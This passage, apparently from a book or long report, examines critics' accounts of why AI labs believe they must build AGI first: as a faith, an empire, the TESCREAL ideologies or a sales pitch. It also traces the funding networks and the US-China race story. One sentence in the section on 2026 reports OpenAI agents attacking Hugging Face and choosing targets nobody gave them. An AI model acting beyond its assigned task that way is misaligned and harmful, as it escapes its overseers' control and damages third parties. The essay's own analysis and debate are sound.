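Critics outside the companies have explained the build-first belief in four main ways: as a faith, as the civilising mission of a new empire, as an ideology with roots in eugenics, and as a sales pitch. Many critics combine them, but the explanations rest on different evidence and imply different things about what goes on inside a lab.

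### Boomers and doomers

Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, was the first journalist to profile OpenAI. She spent three days inside the company in 2019 and found it secretive and competitive, although it claimed to be open and collaborative. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she recalls that OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. She interviewed more than 260 people for the book, according to Big Think. *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports that about 90 of them were current or former OpenAI employees.

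Hao divides the believers at OpenAI into "boomers", who expect AGI to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity. Both groups think AGI is possible and close, and conclude that they need to control it themselves. She calls this quasi-religious because, in her view, no scientific evidence shows that anyone can build AGI, which would make the first premise of the build-first argument a matter of faith.

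Hao's most striking evidence concerns Sutskever. In November 2023, she and Charlie Warzel published an article in *The Atlantic* that drew on her research for the book (Willison, *20th November 2023*, 2023). They reported that Sutskever had led staff in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at a holiday party and had burned a wooden effigy of a misaligned AI at a leadership retreat. In the book, Hao adds that he told his researchers in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." He expected governments to want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection, though he assured the researchers that entering the bunker would be optional. One researcher who was there told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "literally a rapture". Sutskever also worried that someone might cut off his hand to get past a palm scanner, according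 to Australian Book Review's *AI will kill us/save us* (2025).

Most of this evidence concerns one man and the people around him. A bunker can be a practical response to the fear of an attack by a foreign government, and chants at an office party may not reflect what people believe. Hao also cites a 2013 blog post of general start-up advice, written two years before OpenAI existed, in which Altman repeated the saying that "the most successful people build religions" and added that the best way to build one was to build a company. The post shows that he understood how useful a mission could be, and Hao told Scientific American, in *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that she couldn't tell whether he was a believer or just found the beliefs politically useful.

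If the belief works like a faith, newcomers should come to share it and disappointments should do little to weaken it. Hao told Big Think in late 2025 that she had seen both. She said that people she had followed for years changed their views dramatically after joining OpenAI, and that when the public grew more sceptical after the release of GPT-5, the developers "only doubled down". Leo Gao described a staff who mostly had no strong opinion about AGI, which is evidence against the first claim, at least for the company as a whole. Models improved enormously over the following year, which weakens the second claim, because developers who ignored the sceptics in 2025 may have been stubborn but were right about where the technology was going.

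Scholars of religion were studying similar beliefs before OpenAI existed. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci compared futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writers who expected the world to end soon. He argued that both groups felt alienated from a world divided between good and bad, and looked forward to a perfect new world in which they would have purified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, these bodies would be machines running copies of human minds. They trusted evolution and technical progress, rather than God, to bring about the new world.

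Geraci's comparison helps explain why a forecast about computers can feel like destiny. Altman's September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* gives the same impression. It describes how people learned to "melt sand", turned it into chips and ended up with AI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues that starting with sand makes AI look like a natural development rather than the result of choices by particular companies and investors.

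The comparison with religion works less well for people who fear AGI. The ancient writers knew the story would end well for the faithful, but doomers have no such assurance, and many would change their minds if somebody solved alignment. In fieldwork among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, Geraci also found that apocalyptic hopes had little to do with most of their daily work, though popular books about those hopes helped the field win prestige and money. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, makes a simpler objection to calling such people religious. Atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and if that makes a community a religion, Brennan is "all for religion".

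### Empire

In *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*, Hao writes that empire is the only metaphor that captures what the leading AI companies are. Colonial powers seized resources, exploited the labour of the people they conquered, and justified both by claiming to bring progress and by pointing to rival empires. In her account, AI companies take the work of writers and artists without their consent, use huge amounts of land, energy and water, and pay people in poor countries very little to prepare data. They likewise justify this by promising to benefit humanity and by pointing to a rival, either China or another company. She accepts that the companies do not use the violence of colonial empires.

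The build-first argument would then be an old excuse for expansion. Hao gives the founders some credit in her book, writing that OpenAI's mission "may have begun as a sincere stroke of idealism". She was harsher in her interview with Big Think, saying that Musk and Altman had wanted from the start to dominate AI in Google's place. The founders' emails contain evidence for both views, since they clearly show both the rivalry with Google and the fear of what a single owner might do with AGI.

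Some of her best reporting is about labour. She interviewed Kenyan workers whom OpenAI had contracted to help build a filter for its models. They had to read some of the worst material on the internet, as well as similar text that OpenAI had prompted its own models to write, and many suffered psychologically. *Time* reported in 2023 that such workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Another Kenyan worker, Winnie, who helped to train chatbots through a platform called Remotasks, once waited months for a task. When tasks arrived, she would work 22 hours straight to feed her children.

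The evidence on water is less reliable. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. In November 2025 the blogger Andy Masley showed that this figure was far too high, and Hao acknowledged an error in the units. Local people could still object to much lower water use, especially during a drought, but the correction removes one of the book's most dramatic examples.

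Hao also shows how easily OpenAI's leaders reinterpreted their mission. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* quotes her list of the changes. In 2015 the mission meant being a nonprofit that published its research. By 2019 it meant being a company with capped profits, in 2022 releasing ChatGPT as fast as possible, and in 2024 giving people capable tools free or "at a great price". She argues that a mission this vague lets whoever is in charge gather talent and money for almost any purpose.

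Hao's own example of Meta suggests that a company without a mission to justify what it takes doesn't necessarily take less or meet more resistance. She told Democracy Now! that Meta arranged to build a data centre in New Mexico under the name Greater Kudu LLC, and that residents learned who was behind it only after the deal had closed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has long dismissed fears of human extinction, and he didn't need a story about saving humanity to get the land. Ordinary competition explains most of the demand for data, labour and electricity. The mission probably made more difference to recruitment and public goodwill. Hao thinks Altman made OpenAI a nonprofit partly because he couldn't match Google's money and had to attract researchers some other way.

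The review on I'd Rather Be Writing also objects that Hao develops the comparison with only one historical case, the British East India Company, and that AI companies have no armies and must obey national laws. Hao has since argued that the comparison became more apt after Trump returned to office, because the US government now supports the companies' expansion much as the Crown supported the East India Company. The White House's refusal in September 2026 to slow down fits that view, but the Commerce Department's order that Anthropic cut off foreign users does not.

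Hao supports some AI projects. She admires Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that asked its community for permission, collected a couple of hundred hours of speech in a few days, and built a tool to transcribe the Māori language. She also praises AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its developers a Nobel Prize. But AlphaFold came from DeepMind, whose founders set out to build AGI, so the ambition she criticises also led to one of her best examples of an alternative.

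### TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a family of movements. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, they asked which ideologies were driving the race. They studied the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements:

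- Transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance people, for example by making them live much longer.
- Extropianism, the form that organised transhumanism took in the late 1980s and early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that superhuman AI will bring a sudden and radical transformation of the world.
- Cosmism, which in its modern version hopes that people will merge with machines and spread through space.
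- Rationalism, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better.
- Effective altruism, which uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter enormously.

Torres, a former longtermist who coined the acronym, tells the history in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Later transhumanists gathered on the Extropians' mailing list, where Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were both active. Bostrom once wrote there that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He later apologised for using a racial slur in the message but, according to Torres, did not take back the claim about intelligence. Yudkowsky later founded the Rationalist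 website LessWrong, and longtermism grew out of effective altruism. Torres also looks at who backed the AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, whom Torres counts as part of the bundle, invested early in DeepMind, and Musk, Altman and Peter Thiel helped start OpenAI.

Gebru and Torres argue that the bundle promises both a paradise and an apocalypse, with AGI as the route to each. *Whose Safety?* (2026) says that the threat of apocalypse, rather than stopping believers from working on AGI, "animates their quest to develop it first". Gebru and Torres add that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets companies call themselves guardians of humanity while releasing unsafe products. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says that racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

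Their account predicts that people at the labs will belong to several of these movements, be preoccupied with intelligence, and accept harm to people alive now for the sake of a vast future. Anthropic's early staff partly fit the first prediction, since many were effective altruists. Google's co-founder Larry Page seems to fit the last. According to several sources cited in The Obsolete Newsletter, he has called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution" and dismissed efforts to prevent human extinction as "sentimental nonsense". But Musk says he helped start OpenAI because of Page's attitude, so the bundle has to cover both men even though they disagreed about this.

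The acronym TESCREAL also has to cover both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people will die if it slows down. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant visiting the United States would notice that both parties accept elections and free speech, and Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that human minds aren't unique. Brennan thinks that the acronym is useful for pointing out such assumptions, but that Torres wrongly treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. The shared assumptions also can't explain why someone joins the race to build AGI, since Yudkowsky holds them and wants nobody to build it.

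The claim about eugenics has drawn the most criticism. *Against TESCREALISM*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, traces effective altruism to William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Peter Singer, and says none of them is a eugenicist. It argues that a movement isn't eugenicist just because some of its members also belong to another movement that had a eugenicist among its founders. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who discussed their essay on the subject with Bungacast (2025), object that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres leave out. Hughes runs a transhumanist institute, so he is defending his own side. The links between transhumanism and eugenics are real, but they don't show what an engineer at OpenAI thinks in 2026, and Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI may not hold these views.

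*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) replaces TESCREAL with a broader ideology, in which AI executives believe that technology drives history and solves problems better than politics or anything else can. This account fits executives who have never read a longtermist, and it allows longtermism to be a reason either to fear AGI or to build it. However, a general faith in technology would not lead anyone to expect that their own product might kill everyone.

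Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers test a product against its intended use, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system meant to do anything. Gebru and Torres conclude that trying to build AGI is inherently unsafe and that researchers should build systems with a well-defined purpose instead. A company can respond by testing for particular dangers, as the safety frameworks require, though Anthropic has admitted that such tests are often ambiguous.

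### Danger as a sales pitch

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe "AI" as a marketing term. They define hype as persuading people that they must buy or invest in something early or miss out, according to HASTAC's *CBR* (2026). They think people who warn of an AI apocalypse add to the hype by making the industry seem more important than it is, since a machine that could destroy the world must be extremely powerful (Eye's review). They also argue that such warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing, a point Scroll.in emphasises.

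Bender and Hanna also see the build-first argument's appeal to a rival as an old way of raising money. In an extract published by Literary Hub as *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, they write that early AI researchers won money from the American military with exaggerated claims, and that their first tactic was "foregrounding the fight with the Soviets". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar technique in today's companies, which present investment in AGI as an ethical duty, either to avoid a catastrophe or to create a much better world.

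If talk of danger is mainly marketing, we would expect companies to do more of it in public than in private, and more when they need money. Altman's record fits the second prediction. In February 2015, while considering starting a lab, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By September 2024 OpenAI had many customers, and his essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. A reader of The Obsolete Newsletter observed that someone who used fear to raise money and dropped it when it became inconvenient would have behaved this way. The newsletter's author largely agreed that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

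The newsletter gives good evidence against the marketing thesis as an account of the whole industry. If fear sold AI, the people with the most AI to sell should have spread it, but in 2024 Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who said explicitly that AI might end humanity. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven, and Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". In 2014 Zuckerberg, who didn't want politicians to think companies like Facebook would do harm, invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to stop talking about the danger.

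The private record is even harder to explain as marketing. Musk was not addressing customers when he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and Sutskever's email about unscrupulous builders was a reply to a private warning. The surviving emails are only a selection, but they contain the same fears that the founders expressed in public. In 2026 Coxon said that executives were more frightened in private than they admitted to the press, the opposite of what the marketing thesis predicts. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence also seems unlikely to have been meant as promotion for a company about to sell shares.

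Hao told Big Think that she first took the talk of utopia and extinction for "simply rhetoric", but changed her mind after meeting people whose voices trembled as they described AI killing their families. She also reconsidered OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model. Many outsiders had called the decision a publicity stunt, but she now thinks doomers were leading the project and wanted to advance quickly without releasing anything, so that they would have time to make the model safer.

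Sincere fear can still be good for business. It attracts employees who want important work and supports the claim that only a careful company should be trusted with the technology. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a partial slowdown. Bender and Hanna may therefore be right about how companies use talk of danger, even if they are wrong about why people there are afraid.

The critics' claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms is easier to test. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured individuals' concerns, so they can't show whether politicians or journalists, who have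 limited time, neglect one kind of harm when they attend to the other.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on the builders

Yudkowsky and Soares share the builders' fear but think the builders are far too optimistic about what they can do. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare AI researchers to alchemists, who had grand theories and little understanding of their materials. One of their examples is Musk's idea that an AI devoted to finding truth would keep humanity around because people are interesting. They reply that nobody knows how to make an AI care about truth, and that an AI that cared about it would have more efficient ways to find it than keeping people alive and happy.

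Yudkowsky and Soares predict that lab leaders will know the danger in general terms but treat their own plans as an exception. They have in mind hopes like Anthropic's plan to develop safety methods along the way and OpenAI's plan to have AI solve much of the problem. A builder can reply that current models behave better than many pessimists expected, and Hubinger describes most of them as fairly well aligned. But this is only limited evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they are concerned with what happens when a model becomes too powerful to correct, and current models are weaker than that.

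Many people building AI aren't especially optimistic. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and Carlsmith joined Anthropic believing that no company had an adequate plan. They stay because they think somebody will build the technology anyway. Calling them overconfident about alignment misses this part of their reasoning, though they may be too hopeful about how much difference a careful lab can make.

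Hao dismisses Yudkowsky and Soares's book as "squarely doomer rhetoric" with no scientific basis, and says that such warnings help OpenAI by justifying tight control of the technology. The second criticism is fair to make of people who conclude that a trustworthy company should build AGI, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, because they want governments to stop every company from building it, including those that claim to be careful. Hao and Yudkowsky both think OpenAI's leaders tell themselves a flattering story, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Hao thinks the leaders exaggerate what the technology could become, while Yudkowsky thinks they understate the danger.

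### Which parts survived 2026

The critics who thought AGI was a fantasy were writing about much weaker models than those of late 2026. Bender and Hanna's book, which says that AI "has always been more fantasy than reality" according to Publishers Weekly's *The AI Con*, went to press in late 2024. Hao, who finished her book in January 2025, described AGI as "largely rhetorical". In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are (computer scientist Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, October 2026). METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

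These results don't prove that AGI exists or soon will, partly because people still disagree about what would count, but they make it very hard to argue that nobody has scientific grounds for expecting it. Hao's claim that expecting AGI is purely a matter of faith needs the most revision. She also told Scientific American in 2025 that she did not believe AI would ultimately develop agency of its own. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face may have lacked agency in some deep sense, but they chose targets that nobody had given them.

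The religious comparison still fits what some people expect after AGI. One boomer told Hao that once AGI arrived, "everything becomes perfect". She asked how it would feed people who had no food. He wasn't sure, then suggested that it would create trillions of dollars that someone could hand out as cash. When she asked who would do that, he had no coherent answer. Advances in mathematics can't settle who would own the wealth or whether they would share it.

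Hao's reporting on labour and resources does not depend on whether AGI is possible. More capable models may strengthen her argument about power, since a company with a machine that can do most jobs would have more control over other people than one selling an overrated chatbot. Gebru and Torres's point about systems without a defined purpose also holds for more capable models, because such systems become harder to test as they become able to do more. The marketing thesis's claim that warnings of danger depend on imaginary capabilities no longer holds if the capabilities are real, but companies can advertise real capabilities too.

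### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

The build-first argument might be sound even if a critic could show that every lab employee learned it from longtermists, repeated it at company parties and grew rich by acting on it. August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dozing off and seeing a snake seize its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because of experiments. Rejecting a claim only because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres of committing it by using the eugenic origins of transhumanism to discredit later movements.

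A belief's origin can still affect how much we should trust the people who hold it. Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% chance that a particular lab makes the world safer, then learns that nearly all its staff think so. If staff are twice as likely to believe this when it is true as when it is false, the chance rises to about 46%. If hiring, money and company culture would have produced the same belief either way, the outsider learns nothing from the staff's agreement and should return to 30%. Explaining away evidence for a claim isn't evidence against it, so the chance doesn't fall below 30%.

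Why developers believe a premise matters more in some cases than in others. Anyone can check the claim that AGI is coming soon against what models do, so it now matters little whether faith or money persuaded its first believers. The claim that one lab would handle AGI better than its rivals depends much more on the judgment of insiders, who know things about their company that outsiders can't see. If faith, ideology or money would have convinced those insiders whether or not the claim was true, outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence that doesn't rely on their word.

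## How the belief travels between forums, funders and governments

Many people who join a lab first meet the premises of the build-first argument in a student group, a career guide or an online forum. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how this happens in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They chose the subject in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to AI safety. They wanted to know how a small, close-knit community was gaining influence over companies, the media and governments.

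### Forums, career advice, prizes and money

Ahmed and colleagues gave a qualitative account of people who work on AI safety, treating them as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where this group develops and spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a university group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers after work. The same community supplies the books, the career advice and the safety papers.

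Prizes let a funder spread a question without dictating the answer. In September 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its mind about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The offer suggests that the fund was not a closed sect, but entrants still had to work on the fund's questions in the fund's terms.

The fund also gave grants to universities. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that some computer science professors used the money to take a term off teaching, without asking about the ideas behind it. Bankman-Fried's companies also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. His companies went bankrupt that November and the fund closed, but other donors carried on. The largest was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.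 It helped pay for the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Ahmed's most serious complaint is about disclosure. Researchers usually have to declare money from the tobacco industry, but Ahmed and some colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. Readers who don't know about such a connection may mistake agreement within one network for independent agreement.

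A study like this can show that the channels exist and fit together, but not how many people would have worried about AI without them or whether the worry is justified.

### What the links with DeepMind and OpenAI prove

DeepMind founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run. *The New York Times* has reported that Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have enjoyed crediting Yudkowsky, who thinks AGI will kill everyone, but he was in a position to know.

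Bostrom's book came out in 2014, too late to influence DeepMind's founding. It is much more likely to have influenced OpenAI's. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August. Three months before he emailed Musk about a Manhattan Project for AI, Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

Arguments from the forums kept reaching the founders after OpenAI's launch. Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander published "Should AI Be Open?" on his blog, Slate Star Codex. The outsider who warned Musk about giving research away linked to the post, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Sutskever answered Alexander's argument within the hour.

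The best-documented financial link dates from March 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. By OpenAI's account, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so the grant was roughly a fifth of its donations. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky lived with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic.

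Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and voted to remove Altman in 2023. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. People in the same network thus helped fund OpenAI, tried to change its leadership, and joined its main rival.

These links prove that the founders knew the arguments and that the people making those arguments had access to the founders. They are weaker evidence that the arguments caused anyone to start a company. Torres told Hendrix that without the TESCREAL ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". But Legg had finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, before Thiel invested, and the heads of several Chinese companies, with no known influence from Yudkowsky, now say they want to build AGI. The introduction to Thiel probably mattered most for timing,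 because few investors in 2010 would have funded such a project.

The idea that careful people should build first was also partly Yudkowsky's. He helped found his institute in 2000 to create superhuman AI, and for years he hoped that careful researchers would build a safe version before anyone built a dangerous one. He later decided that nobody knew how to make it safe, but by then other people had adopted the plan and had the money to try it.

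People in the field answer that recruiting is normal and that they do it openly. Cancer researchers also run fellowships and look for donors, and this isn't taken as evidence that cancer isn't real. *Building the field of AI safety* says the number of people working full time on AI safety grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, and attributes much of the growth to deliberate recruitment and training.

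People in AI safety also say that outsiders overestimate how much they agree. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people in the field, who were asked to set aside others' opinions and to name big mistakes their community had made. Their answers were more divided than the idea of a single "epistemic community" would suggest. Some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic has also appeared on the forums that Ahmed and colleagues studied.

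The charge of insularity is harder to answer, and some insiders accept part of it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. This criticism came from inside the network, since Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. When someone posted the abstract of the *First Monday* paper on LessWrong, it drew three comments, all about how hard it was to read or who had written it. That response is consistent with the charge of insularity, though three comments are a tiny sample.

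### How a forecast attracts money and people

The sociology of expectations is the study of how shared forecasts affect what people build. Harro van Lente, who helped develop it in the 1990s, described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Engineers say that a technology is coming, and funders pay for it. Competitors then join in because they fear being left out, and their arrival makes the forecast look more credible. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, worked partly this way. Chipmakers planned around it because they assumed their rivals would, which helped keep it true for decades.

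OpenAI's founders knew that expectations mattered. In November 2015 Musk told Brockman to announce much more than $100 million, to "avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. A few days before the launch he wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". OpenAI announced the $1 billion but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. It went on to raise about a seventh of that amount in donations. Researchers joined, and their work made the company's ambitions more believable.

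A forecast can attract money and still be wrong. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build computers that could reason. The United States, afraid of falling behind, started its Strategic Computing Initiative the next year and spent about $1 billion on it. Both projects produced useful research, but neither produced thinking machines. Expectations can start a race, because a race consists of people's efforts to win, but they can't make the technology work.

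Applied to the claim that a race is under way and "we must run", the process has five steps:

1. A company or an adviser says that a rival is racing to build AGI.
2. Officials and investors who believe this provide money, chips and lighter regulation.
3. The company uses them to build faster.
4. The rival sees the faster progress, and perhaps hears the speeches, and speeds up too.
5. The company points to the rival's progress as proof that it was right.

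This process doesn't require anyone to lie. In an example based on Askell and colleagues' model of cooperation, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If alarming reports lower both sides' estimates from 60% to 40%, both will race, even though their goals haven't changed.

Warnings against a race can have the same effect. Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* was such a warning, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the scenario predicts a race without endorsing one. But Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* highlights a passage in which American leaders believe they must keep going or "catastrophically lose to China". The scenario could easily convince a reader more that China is racing than that the United States shouldn't race. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

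### Is China racing to build AGI?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, published before most governments had an AI policy, Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race. They warned that developers could cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI that would encourage countries to work together.

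Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the strongest versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his central claim that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant ways remains one. On this view, the real race to AGI is among companies based mainly in the United States.

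China's policies are mostly consistent with his view. Transformer reports that the country's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, a step that a state AGI project would probably require. Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to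 superintelligence.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that the rivalry itself is real. In slides for a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh quoted China's 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. In 2025 the Bank of China promised the AI industry a trillion yuan (nearly $140 billion) over five years. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American controls on technology provoke Chinese retaliation and then harsher controls.

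The strongest objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that Chinese companies may be trying to build AGI even though Beijing has no programme to do so. The American government had no AGI programme either when OpenAI and Anthropic began. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The Lowy Institute describes Chinese models as close behind American ones, and thinks that if Americans built superintelligence, Chinese labs could probably do the same soon after.

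A close follower is still a different threat from a state about to win. It gives an American company reason to expect competition, but much less reason to skip precautions to gain a few months. The Lowy analysis also casts doubt on whether coming first would bring a lasting advantage, citing the United States' failure to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin similarly accepts that the competition is real but questions whether there is one finish line with a permanent prize.

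Misjudging a rival can be dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have often overestimated Chinese AI, and warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in an arms race may take catastrophic risks. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs showed the next year that the United States was ahead, but it kept building missiles. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States. The American lead was one of several reasons Soviet leaders built them, as was their retreat in the Cuban missile crisis.

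There are signs that something similar could happen with AI. The China scholar Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant remarked that the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is one anecdote, but it shows how the rival's response in the fourth step might begin. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports the same point from contributors to a Cambridge project run by Verity Harding, formerly DeepMind's head of policy. They argue that the power of the race story depends less on its accuracy than on its capacity to make itself come true.

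### The China argument in Washington

AI companies have used China as an argument for funding, against regulation, and for regulating their rivals. Yi-Ling Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, cites a *New Yorker* report of one request for funding. According to the report, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch".

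The argument later became a standard reply to proposed rules. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, California's first major AI safety bill, would let China take the lead. The next year, when Congress considered blocking state AI laws, advertisements said that "we can't let China get the upper hand", Lawfare reports. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the White House's AI plan, to support requests such as more data centres and freer use of copyrighted work.

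Politicians of both parties now use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America "has to beat China" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". In his testimony, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage.

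Fear of China has also spread through the philanthropic network. Open Philanthropy funded two think tanks, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking. According to *Wired*, several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office were involved in the key work on the administration's October 2022 controls on chip exports to China. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford. This is a clear route from a research community to a policy, but other people also wanted the controls. The government justified them mainly by China's military use of advanced computing, and announced them before ChatGPT had made AGI a common topic in Washington.

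Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same fear of China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips so that democracies can build powerful AI first. Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The two companies could sincerely disagree about what would work, but each favours the policy that suits its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use them. Fear of China is therefore a better explanation of why Washington listens to both companies than of what either one asks for.

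### What national security professionals think

Officials who want to check such claims often depend on the companies that make them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2 September 2026) announced the results of a survey of national security professionals. One respondent complained of "dependence on industry voices" and "no independent capacity for evaluation".

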